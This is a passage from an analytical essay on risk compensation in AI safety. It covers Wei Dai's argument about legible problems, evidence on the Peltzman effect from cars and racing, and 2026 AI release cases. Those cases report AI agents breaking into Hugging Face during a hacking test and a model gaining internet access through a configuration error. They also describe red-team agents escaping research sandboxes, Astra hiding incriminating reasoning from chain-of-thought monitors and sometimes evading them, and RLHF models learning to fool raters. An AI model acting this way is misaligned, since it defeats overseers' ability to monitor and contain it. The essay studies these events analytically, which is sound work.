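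If safety work doubles and the developer doesn't notice, the chance of survival rises to 78%. Trammell therefore prefers techniques that people underrate. He mentions secret safety work as an extreme case, but notes that a developer normally has to know about a technique to use it. A commenter on his post suggests the more practical policy of telling people when they greatly overestimate how much a project has reduced risk.

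The rule about direction can fail when capability has a maximum. With a maximum of 3, the overconfident developer, which always doubles, reaches it at $S=2$, whereas a well-informed one doesn't reach it until $S=4$. Increasing safety work from 2 to 4 then raises the overconfident developer's chance of survival from 22% to 47%, but lowers the well-informed developer's from 61% to 47%. The overconfident developer is already at the maximum, so it can't respond to the extra safety work by building anything more capable.

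### Dai's argument about legible problems

Decision-makers can be right about everything a technique does and still be wrong about what remains to be done. Wei Dai, who has spent years trying to draw attention to neglected AI safety problems, built an argument on this in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. The argument has four steps:

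1. Leaders probably won't deploy an AI system, or allow others to deploy it, while a legible problem appears unsolved.
2. Solving a legible problem therefore brings forward the deployment of AI that matches or surpasses people.
3. Illegible problems don't hold up deployment, so researchers then have less time to solve them.
4. Making an illegible problem legible gives leaders a reason to wait, and so does more good than solving a problem they already recognise.

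Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for anyone trying to prevent an existential catastrophe. He also thinks making an illegible problem legible is better than working on it directly, because researchers are unlikely to solve a problem and get the solution into deployed systems while the people in charge don't understand what the solution is for.

His examples of problems that are legible to most AI companies are models that say they want to cause human extinction and models that help terrorists build biological weapons. He left examples of illegible problems out of the original post because readers who didn't recognise an example would probably dismiss it. After many requests, he published a list that includes the possibility that power gained through AI will corrupt the people who hold it, and the danger of relying on AI systems that are bad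 at philosophy.

A hypothetical example shows how much the first step matters. Suppose deployment is safe only if researchers have solved two problems, and leaders recognise only one of them. Researchers will solve the recognised problem in ten years, or in five if more of them work on it. Each year, they have a 10% chance of solving the overlooked problem. Leaders who wait will deploy as soon as researchers have solved the recognised problem, while those who don't wait will deploy in five years regardless.

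| Chance that leaders wait | Chance of safe deployment with no extra work | With faster work on the recognised problem | If leaders come to recognise the overlooked problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65% | 41% | 100% |
| 50% | 33% | 41% | 50% |
| 25% | 16% | 41% | 25% |
| 0% | 0% | 41% | 0% |

Faster work on the recognised problem does harm if leaders are certain to wait, because it leaves five fewer years for the overlooked one, but it is the only work that helps if they are certain not to wait. On average, it does good as long as the chance that leaders wait is below 63%. Making the overlooked problem legible is the better choice once that chance is above 41%. Between 41% and 63%, Dai would therefore be right that making the overlooked problem legible is worth more, but faster work on the recognised problem would still do good. The table also favours Dai's side by assuming that the attempt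 to persuade leaders succeeds.

### Whether leaders wait

Several people in the discussion of Dai's post doubt that leaders will wait for the safety problems they can see to be solved. One calls the belief that they will wait the "halt assumption" and points out that unsolved alignment problems are already visible, yet nobody powerful is moving to stop AI development. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expects competition to push leaders to deploy a system even after someone has clearly shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe.

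Dai replies that his critics can replace "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment", and that work on those problems would still have low or negative value. This change preserves his reasoning but limits the argument to problems that would delay a release, and there may be few of them.

Dai's argument may not cover the case that prompted his post. He had been trying to understand why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes how Claude should behave. One critic thinks it extremely unlikely that Anthropic would slow down because that document wasn't good enough. If that's right, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon without Carlsmith, but with worse instructions and a higher risk of AI taking over.

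Companies' past behaviour doesn't settle the matter. As another commenter says, current releases may not be dangerous enough to make leaders wait. Anthropic did delay general access to Mythos-class models for about two months in 2026 because it lacked adequate safeguards. But a company's written promises may not bind it for long. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on that policy, notes that Anthropic can change it at any time and concludes that outsiders mostly have to trust the company.

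Leaders who understand a danger may also see it as a reason to go faster. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks the best argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. Pachocki adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. A leader who reasons like this might continue even after researchers had made every problem legible. Making a problem legible helps only if somebody acts on it, so the fourth step of Dai's argument would then fail along with the first.

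### Opposing good work because of how others may respond

One commenter is suspicious of arguments like this one, which oppose a straightforward improvement on the grounds that others will respond badly to it. He says the standard reply is that "good things are good", and that a more sophisticated reply might be to work on the bad response itself instead of doing less good. He doesn't necessarily endorse either reply.

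Dai answers that the case against advancing AI capabilities has the same form. The commenter objects that capabilities research directly builds something dangerous. Dai replies that a theoretical advance doesn't produce a system by itself, and that even a finished system does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. That second point isn't quite right, because a sufficiently capable system could do harm during training or testing.

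The analogy does show that Dai's argument doesn't fail merely because the harm depends on other people's choices. But a better safety technique removes some danger, so it does net harm only if people's response to it adds more danger than it removed, whereas a capability advance may bring no safety gain at all. Dai therefore needs to show that the lost time matters more than the problem researchers have solved, and the form of the argument can't establish that.

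### Who understands a problem, and when

Dai admits that legibility is a matter of degree but treats it as all-or-nothing for simplicity. This matters most in his advice to organisations. He warns that work on an illegible problem can suddenly turn from good to bad if someone makes that problem legible while others remain illegible, and he wants organisations to be ready to switch. A commenter objects that if leaders come to understand a problem gradually, trying to solve it is probably a good way to help them understand it.

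Research can also be useful when it fails to solve a problem. Another commenter considers research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. If defences against them keep failing, the results could support more cautious policies. The problem is already legible, but the research would show leaders how far they are from a solution, which would give them a reason to wait.

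Dai compares problems that are equally easy to work on, but one critic argues that legible problems, the ones people understand, are usually easier. Shortly before AI becomes dangerously capable, researchers may be able to demonstrate the main problems in experiments and test one solution after another. The critic thinks this could be the most valuable time to do safety research, and that it would be a mistake to leave a problem just as it became possible to solve. The critic concedes that more people will be working on it by then, so each extra researcher may add less.

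A problem can also be legible to one group but not another. One commenter suggests that if the typical voter understood the risk as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does, society probably wouldn't let anyone try to build human-level AI. On this view, the main task is to explain to the public what safety researchers already know.

Dai says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, concentrates too much on the danger that misaligned AI will take over. He thinks it is dangerous to depend on this one argument, because if someone makes a breakthrough in alignment, the public and policymakers will see no remaining reason to hold back, even though many other problems will be unsolved. This false confidence could arise even if the breakthrough is genuine.

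Another commenter doubts that researchers who study current models disagree with Dai's reasoning. These researchers may think the problems they work on are still illegible to company leaders but will eventually become obvious, as ChatGPT and reports of AI-related psychosis have already made some problems more obvious. In that case, it makes sense to have solutions ready. Dai is more pessimistic about whether leaders will recognize the importance of philosophical problems in time, so he puts more weight on persuasion. Much of the dispute is therefore about which problems leaders will notice without help.

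Another suggestion is to persuade leaders that there are probably problems they can't see, so that they stop basing decisions only on the ones they can. Dai agrees that persuading them may be the most important illegible problem. If it worked, nobody would have to explain each obscure problem separately. However, leaders would still not know when they had waited long enough, and a company with impatient investors may find such a vague warning easy to ignore.

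### When a legible problem has to come first

Dai anticipates a reply from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has defended work on RLHF. As Dai restates it, progress on a less legible problem may depend on solving a more legible one first. Researchers may need to learn how to align current models, through work such as RLHF, before they can find methods that will still work on much more capable ones.

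Dai questions how strong this dependence is and how promising existing approaches to the harder task are. He would also ask Christiano whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

If researchers can't begin the harder problem until they have solved the easier one, and leaders deploy as soon as the easier one is solved, researchers will have no time to work on the harder one before deployment. Solving the easier problem sooner doesn't help unless something else delays deployment. Christiano's reply is much stronger if researchers learn useful things about the harder problem while solving the easier one, or if the easier problem wasn't delaying deployment.

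Dai's argument also assumes that illegible problems must be solved before deployment. One critic thinks most of the philosophical ones could wait if the AI is corrigible, meaning people can still correct it afterwards. Someone would then have to decide when and how to correct it, and the critic accepts that this is a serious difficulty because public pressure could replace right answers with wrong ones. He thinks it is easier to solve than Dai does, though. Another commenter argues that many philosophical problems matter only once AI is extremely capable, so they can be left to aligned superintelligent AI. That depends on the AI being good at philosophy, which is one of the things Dai fears people are overlooking.

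### Fixes that make hidden problems worse

The commenter who was suspicious of Dai's reasoning thinks the methods researchers use on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse, and gives RLHF as his main example. He isn't very concerned that progress on legible problems will make people overconfident. Dai answers that it seems reasonable to worry about both.

The commenter doesn't explain how this happens, but the 2017 robot hand suggests one way. The judges rewarded whatever looked like grasping, so training also reinforced movements that only looked right on camera. Similarly, a model trained on human ratings can learn to avoid the mistakes that raters notice while keeping, or even learning, behaviour that they mistake for good work.

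If that happens, the technique can raise risk even if no developer deploys sooner or builds anything more capable. Deployment decisions would still affect how many people were exposed to the hidden problem, but delaying the release wouldn't remove it. Removing it would require a better training method, or tests that don't depend on the same human judgements.

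## Estimating the size of the response from other fields

The models do not determine the size of the response, and nobody has measured it for AI. But economists have spent fifty years trying to measure how drivers respond to safer cars.

Their results are easier to compare as offsets, meaning the share of the expected safety gain that is lost because people drive differently. If a device would cut deaths by 10% with driving unchanged, but deaths actually fall by 6%, the offset is 40%. An offset of 100%, called full compensation, means deaths stay the same, and above 100% they rise.

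### Peltzman and his critics

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required several safety features in new cars. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists seat belts for all occupants, a steering column that absorbs energy, a windscreen that resists penetration, a dual braking system and a padded instrument panel. To find out how many lives these rules had saved, Sam Peltzman estimated how many people would have died without them, using past trends in road deaths along with economic and other variables, and compared that estimate with the actual death toll.

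The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result Peltzman was most confident about, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He argued that drivers trade risk against time. Once a crash is less likely to hurt them, they drive more aggressively, so they have more crashes and hit more pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. His monograph *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975) was more cautious, describing the evidence as broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

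The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of how many people would have died without the safety standards. If 100 people would have died and 95 did, the standards saved five lives. If a model wrongly predicts 95 deaths without the standards, it will show no lives saved, and researchers may wrongly infer that riskier driving cancelled the benefit. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected Peltzman's assumptions, model and data, and argued that evidence Peltzman had left out showed the standards were reducing deaths. A reanalysis of the original data found numerous errors, and Peltzman's model failed to predict death rates even for the years before regulation.

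Other economists then re-estimated the effect. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offset. But *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (Traynor, 1993) used reports of individual accidents and concluded that both aggressive and inattentive driving probably increase as driving becomes safer.

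Peltzman no longer defends the details of his study. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, an interview with Chris Strong, he calls it "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He adds that his critics accept the basic theory and that the continuing debate is about the size of the response in particular cases. Later research, in driving and elsewhere, has generally found that the response offsets less than half of the direct gain.

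A full offset would have been surprising for these particular features, because drivers had little reason to respond to them. Fear of being impaled on the steering column isn't the main thing limiting most commuters' speed, and nothing on an ordinary trip reminds them that the column would now collapse in a crash.

### Racing drivers

Racing drivers should show the effect more clearly than commuters do, because they gain a lot by taking risks and are very good at judging them. NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, also avoids many of the complications of ordinary roads. The cars are similar, the organisers decide which safety equipment everyone uses, and races mostly don't take place in the rain.

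Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong support for offsetting behaviour in NASCAR data. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) gives their main estimate, which is that reckless driving increased by about 2% when cars became 10% safer. Suppose this means that each accident was 10% less likely to injure the driver and that there were 2% more accidents. Injuries would then fall to $0.90\times1.02=0.918$ of their old level, a drop of 8.2% instead of 10%, so the extra accidents would offset about 18% of the safety gain. Jayski's *Study* (2007), a news report on the same research, also reports that total injuries fell although accidents rose.

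Andrew Maness later analyzed 662 races between 1994 and 2013. According to the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014), he found that a 10% improvement in safety increased recklessness by as much as 3.8%, which gives an offset of about 34% by the same calculation. Three improvements in that period (a head-and-neck restraint called the HANS device, a softer barrier and a redesigned car) together increased the number of wrecked vehicles by 3.6%.

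Trammell mentions NASCAR as a field where the evidence for a large compensation effect is apparently especially strong. The evidence that drivers respond is strong, but these two estimates of the response are not large. One reason is probably that safety equipment prevents only part of the harm from a crash. A driver who walks away has still lost the race and wrecked the car, so he still has reason to avoid crashing.

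*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* reports a much bigger response in Formula One. It estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a full offset. The response may have been bigger because fear had been holding these drivers back more. Formula One in the 1960s was deadly enough that a driver might well have gone slower than the car allowed in order to stay alive.

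When a safety measure leads people to take more risks, even a small increase in risk-taking endangers those the measure doesn't protect. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety regulation led to more accidents on the track and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) notes that their data cover the introduction of the HANS device, which protects a driver's neck but doesn't protect a mechanic in the pit lane. If accidents rise by 2%, the driver is still better off because each one is less likely to hurt him, but the mechanic faces 2% more accidents with no added protection.

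Grabiszewski and Horenstein (2023), in *Unraveling the Peltzman Effect*, challenge this line of research with data from iRacing, an online racing simulator. They too detected a Peltzman effect at first, but it disappeared once they accounted for each driver's skill. Studies of real racing could contain the same error if they don't fully measure skill. However, nobody can die in a simulator, so crashes there lack the danger that safety equipment reduces. Sobel and Nesbit also partly addressed the problem by following five long-serving drivers, including Richard Petty, and found that they had more accidents as their cars became safer. This compares the same people over time, although the skill of a driver like Petty may have changed over two decades.

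### Seat-belt laws and anti-lock brakes

Seat-belt laws provide some of the best evidence from ordinary roads, because American states adopted them at different times. Researchers can compare the change in deaths in a state that has just passed a law with the change over the same period in states that haven't. They can also look at deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, which should rise if belted drivers become careless, since belts don't protect people outside the car.

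*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than the government had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data and newer statistical methods. It found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. In the main results, deaths outside cars didn't change.

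A few exceptions to this result leave room for a small response. When Anderson and colleagues weighted states by population, deaths among people outside cars rose significantly in three of four estimates after states moved from a weaker law to a stricter one. Another version showed a significant increase for 1983 to 1997, but the increase was not significant when they added data up to 2019.

Observations of drivers give a similar result. When Newfoundland enforced a seat belt law, belt use rose from 16% to 77%, while use barely changed in Nova Scotia, which had no law at the time. Observers measured speed, following distance, left turns across traffic and stopping at amber lights in both provinces. Driving changed in much the same way in each, except that Newfoundlanders slowed down on expressways, where risk compensation predicts they would speed up.

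Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are less willing to treat seat belts as a case where drivers compensate little. Crash tests and studies of accident reports suggest that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole states suggest about 10%. Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that these studies measure different things, but attribute the difference largely to methods that ignore how drivers behave and look only at crashes.

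Much of the gap could arise without any change in driving, because a law makes no difference to motorists who already wore a belt or who still don't. Suppose a belt cuts its wearer's chance of death by 45%, and a law persuades an extra 20% of motorists to wear one. Deaths would then fall by roughly 10% even if nobody drove differently. An assessor therefore has to know how many people started using a safety measure before using the difference between laboratory and population results to estimate compensation.

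Anti-lock brakes seem to have produced a larger response. In Munich, researchers compared taxis with anti-lock brakes to otherwise identical taxis without them. Over three years, the two groups had about the same crash rate, though the rate for the anti-lock taxis was, if anything, slightly higher. Other studies in Canada, Denmark and Germany found that people with these brakes tended to drive faster, follow more closely and brake later. Maheshri and Winston also cite their 2006 study with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of anti-lock brakes and early airbags.

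A driver notices better brakes every time she brakes hard, and can respond immediately by following more closely and driving faster. A seat belt offers nothing comparable on a normal journey. But the response to anti-lock brakes varies. One estimate is that they reduce crashes between vehicles by 18% and increase run-off-road crashes by 35%. Motorcycles with anti-lock brakes were 37% less likely to be in a fatal crash than models without them, though their buyers may already have been more careful riders.

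More recent technology has also produced a net gain. In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) studied systems that brake automatically or warn drivers who drift out of their lane. They combined records of every car registered in Texas from 2010 to 2018 with police accident reports, and compared versions of the same model that received the technology at different times. For example, the most expensive version of the Acura MDX had it from 2015 and the middle version from 2018, but the cheapest did not get it during the study.

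The systems reduced a motorist's risk of any accident by 11 to 14%, and of a fatal accident involving no other vehicle by about a third. The effect on fatal accidents between vehicles was small and uncertain. These figures already include the effect of any extra recklessness, so they show that drivers didn't cancel the benefit. They don't show how much of the benefit was lost to any extra recklessness, because that would require knowing how many accidents the systems would have prevented if driving had stayed the same.

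### When a whole community relaxes

A levee is a bank that keeps a river off the surrounding land. Once it exists, the land looks safe and people build on it. If a large flood then breaches the levee, it can do more damage than it would have done without the levee, because there is more to destroy.

Suppose a levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from one in ten to one in a hundred, and the value of the buildings behind it grows 20-fold. Expected flood damage doubles, though the town may still be worth having there. This response can build up without anyone being reckless, through many separate decisions over several decades, as a council approves houses, a bank lends money for them and families move in. Most of those families didn't live on the floodplain before, so a study of how the original residents behaved would miss nearly all of the effect.

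Some people fear a similar response to solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Governments that expected it to work might put less effort into cutting emissions. Researchers can test whether reading about geoengineering makes individuals less willing to support cuts, but this measures only an early step in the response. The response that matters would come from governments and companies, and might not begin until the technology looked ready to use.

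### What these studies can miss

Researchers can mistake a slow response for no response if they stop measuring too soon. Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2020) describes research in which the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT filmed people in cars with driver-assistance systems. Drivers became disengaged as they grew comfortable with the technology, so a test in the first week would have measured them when they were most attentive.

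Different measurements can also return to normal at different speeds. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, people seem to have driven more carefully because the roads felt dangerous. Building Speed reports that insurance claims fell by 40% and were back to normal after six weeks, but that deaths took two years to return to their old level. A researcher with only the claims data would conclude that the extra caution had ended within six weeks.

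Anderson and colleagues checked for a delayed response to seat belt laws. In one version of their analysis, strict laws reduced deaths inside cars by about 5% in the first year and by almost 9% after four years or more. The benefit should have shrunk if drivers had gradually offset the protection by taking more risks, so its growth is good evidence against slow compensation, at least by people who were already on the road.

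New users are harder to detect. Anderson and colleagues measure deaths per mile driven, which is the right measure of whether driving became more dangerous. But suppose safer cars cut deaths per mile by 10% and also led people to drive 20% more miles. Total deaths would rise by 8%, and the study would still show a 10% improvement. Racing data have a similar gap, because they don't record who took up the sport only after it became less deadly. Comparing cars with and without automatic braking cannot identify people who would not have driven without it.

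This omission matters less for seat belts than for many other technologies. Nearly everyone who wanted to drive in 1985 was already driving, so seat belts could attract few new drivers. When people are avoiding an activity because it is dangerous, new users could make up most of the response to a safety improvement.

### How AI compares

AI deployment resembles the cases with large responses in several ways. Like a taxi driver with better brakes, a developer can turn a safety gain directly into performance, by giving a system more power or less supervision. Developers also compete closely and usually know about their own safeguards, whereas many motorists don't know how their steering column would behave in a crash. And much of the harm from an accident could fall on people outside the company, who are like the mechanic in the pit lane if a technique protects the developer better than it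 protects them.

Other features point towards a small response. A safeguard usually removes one danger and leaves the developer exposed to others, such as lawsuits, angry customers and an unreliable product. Similarly, a racing driver who is better protected from injury still has reason to avoid a crash, which could lose the race and wreck the car. Developers that aren't holding back much over safety also have little caution to give up, so a safeguard will probably change their behaviour little, as with commuters who weren't driving slowly out of fear.

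Early evidence may miss the slower part of a developer's response, which is building a more capable system. Similarly, data from the first few years after a levee is built would show a dry floodplain and few new houses.

Someone might still hope to borrow a number from racing. Let $d$ be the danger of each use and $n$ the amount of use, as at the start, and suppose the response follows

$$\frac{n_1}{n_0}=\left(\frac{d_0}{d_1}\right)^e.$$

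When $e$ is zero, behaviour doesn't change. When it is one, the change in behaviour fully offsets the safety gain, and above one, total risk rises. If we treat recklessness as use, Sobel and Nesbit's estimate gives an $e$ of about 0.19. If the same value held for an AI safeguard that made each use 100 times less dangerous, use would grow only 2.4-fold and total risk would fall by almost 98%.

That calculation applies an estimate for a 10% improvement to a 100-fold one, and the racing data don't show that $e$ stays the same over such a range. It also multiplies the existing level of activity, $n_0$. If a developer is keeping a system switched off, $n_0$ is zero, so $e$ can't be used to predict whether a new technique will lead the developer to switch it on.

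The averages are also hard to apply to AI. The seat-belt results describe many millions of drivers, so a few unusually reckless people barely affect them. But a handful of companies make most of the important decisions about advanced AI, and one of them could determine the outcome. Researchers studying AI also can't check their conclusions against tens of thousands of deaths a year, as road researchers can, so they will have to judge a developer's response mainly by what it builds and releases.

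## Looking for the response in actual AI releases

To tell whether a safeguard led to a release, an assessor needs to know what the developer was holding back, what changed, what it then released, and what it would have done without the safeguard. AI companies now publish a good deal about their delays and safeguards, but they rarely say what they would have done without the safeguards, and most of the disagreement about the cases below is over that question.

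### RLHF and the success of ChatGPT

RLHF is the oldest of these cases. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected simple RLHF to have problems because people can't always judge the consequences of a model's actions. But researchers couldn't properly study those problems, or build better methods on RLHF, until someone had made the simple version work. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it was impractical to train a model on expensive human judgements.

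His critics reply that RLHF turned language models into a business. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after launch. One critic in the comments credits most of this success to RLHF, and thinks ChatGPT advanced AI capabilities research as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have.

Christiano disputes how much credit RLHF deserves for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on examples of good answers and its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF, and he thinks the successor was only modestly better. He thinks ChatGPT became popular because ordinary people could easily talk to it and hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that training on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect. Another commenter had tested text-davinci-002 in conversation and found it unimpressive, whereas ChatGPT seemed better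 on its first day. However, that comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the underlying training data.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. The critic guesses that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5%. Christiano accepts that figure and guesses that the extra money could bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thinks this money would speed up progress three to five times as much as other AI investment, or by three to ten weeks. He also sees a small chance that ChatGPT greatly intensified the race between companies, which could matter more than the money.

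Christiano and the critic disagree more about what would have happened without Christiano's work. Christiano thinks that John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic answers that Schulman cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had convinced him that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. The critic adds that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had built its own RLHF system by then. Guest and colleagues say that public funding for alignment work that mainly makes AI more useful might just replace work that companies would have done themselves. If so, the funding does little good but also doesn't speed up deployment much.

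Christiano also thinks delay would have achieved little, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He expects researchers to do most of the useful safety work when systems are close to being dangerous, so he would rather see gradual progress before then. He compares keeping AI bad at following instructions to keeping the tax code painful so that voters will oppose new taxes. One commenter isn't persuaded, arguing that more advanced AI would also help reckless people and that it would be better still if everyone agreed not to rush.

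Even if the critics are right about ChatGPT's success, this is weak evidence of risk compensation in the strict sense. OpenAI was already selling text-davinci-002 to software developers, and nothing in the dispute suggests that it was holding back a chatbot for fear of a catastrophe. The critic says the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was stopping them from saying controversial things. If so, the restraint that RLHF removed was fear of embarrassment. A reply in the same discussion attributes the earlier chatbots' failures to much weaker models.

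GPT-4 fits the claim better. Guest and colleagues note that nobody thinks OpenAI meant to release the early version that had been trained only for helpfulness, so the release did depend on harmlessness training. But Christiano thinks cruder methods can fix most of the problems that RLHF fixes. If so, OpenAI would probably have released GPT-4 without RLHF, perhaps later or with clumsier restrictions.

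### Microsoft released Sydney anyway

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, may show what happens to a product without RLHF. The critic calls Sydney "economically unviable" and predicts that Microsoft will need RLHF to fix it. His argument depends on a guess by the writer Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney on example conversations rather than with RLHF. If that guess is right, the lack of RLHF explains why Sydney threatened people instead of being a chatbot they wanted.

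But Microsoft did release Sydney. Poor alignment may have made the chatbot worse without keeping it off the market. If so, a better alignment technique would have affected how many people used it more than whether it was released.

Sydney also made the public more aware that AI can misbehave, which is why Guest and colleagues suggest that fixing it sooner might have been a mistake. In response to the general complaint that RLHF hides problems, Christiano argues that researchers can still train models without it and study what goes wrong. That works for researchers, but the public mostly sees what companies release. ChatGPT also raised public awareness, though mainly of how capable AI had become. To count the loss of a warning like Sydney against RLHF, one would need to know whether Sydney made any company or government more careful, and by how much.

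### Anthropic waited after dropping its promise to wait

The cases from 2026 are closer to the claim, because developers delayed finished or nearly finished systems and gave safety as the reason. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, which seems to conflict with its decision in April to withhold Mythos Preview from the general public because it lacked them.

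One explanation is that the old pledge covered development, whereas in April Anthropic held back only general release. Fable 5's classifiers and Mythos 5's lighter safeguards likewise affected who could use the system and for what, while the company continued to develop it.

Anthropic's April statement implies that, without the classifiers, the public would have had to wait. Its February policy and its preparations for a stock-market listing suggest that it wouldn't have waited indefinitely. The most likely alternative is probably a later release, a release to fewer people or one with cruder restrictions. In that case, the classifiers may have brought some use forward, but they also protected against misuse that would eventually have become possible anyway. The case for risk compensation is much stronger if the alternative was no general release for years.

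### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI described a similar sequence in more detail. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability, some of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, on 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model called Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

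OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest deployment models for two weeks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said that its largest planned training run would stay on hold until smaller experiments had produced more evidence of alignment. It also estimated that new monitoring increased the computing needed for the monitored activity by about 20%. A company indifferent to the danger would have had little reason to accept these delays and extra computing unless it feared regulators or bad publicity.

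The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. GPT-6 Astra came out two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Most customers got a version that refused many hacking requests. OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to give defenders wider access later.

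OpenAI's figures allow a rough ratio test of one safeguard. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If Astra would have refused as often as Sol without its new training, the training cut the share of requests that got through from 41% to 8.5%. In that case, the training can't have raised the total risk from such requests if OpenAI was at least 21% likely to release Astra without it.

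That assumes each attacker tries once. If an attacker makes ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds 59% of the time at Astra's refusal rate and 99.5% of the time at Sol's. OpenAI would then need to have been at least 59% likely to release Astra anyway. Monitoring of risky accounts should reduce the number of attempts, so the required likelihood may be lower. A safeguard that stops most individual requests may still be much less effective against someone who keeps trying.

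The figures for the model's own misbehaviour are also encouraging but hard to interpret. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misalignment as Sol. If customers give Astra more than twice as many tasks as they gave Sol, the total number of serious problems could still rise. Flags that depend on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, might also miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, which would make the improvement look larger than it is. OpenAI found that Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to put incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

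OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it broke safety restrictions less often overall. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time and Astra never did.

The larger response may come after the launch, so a study of the launch alone would miss it. OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards would at first obstruct users more than it ultimately intended, and that it planned to reduce unnecessary interruptions and widen access. Making the safeguards more accurate would help legitimate users without reducing safety, but relaxing them because nothing has gone wrong yet would be ordinary risk compensation.

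### Restarting training after a second pause

In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

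The fixes increased exposure compared with leaving the models switched off, but they reduced the danger compared with training as it had been before the pause, since the old systems had been easier to escape from than OpenAI knew. The second comparison is probably closer to the truth, because a company that sells AI models was never likely to stop permanently. More realistically, OpenAI might have waited a few more weeks or restarted with weaker protections.

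It also matters whether the repairs work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. If any of the patches failed, OpenAI restarted training with more confidence than it should have had.

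### GPT-6.1 stayed on the shelf and GPT-6.2 did not

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Here a test result made a developer more cautious. OpenAI evidently still sold the lighter GPT-6.1 Sol, since Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) compares its price with the next version's.

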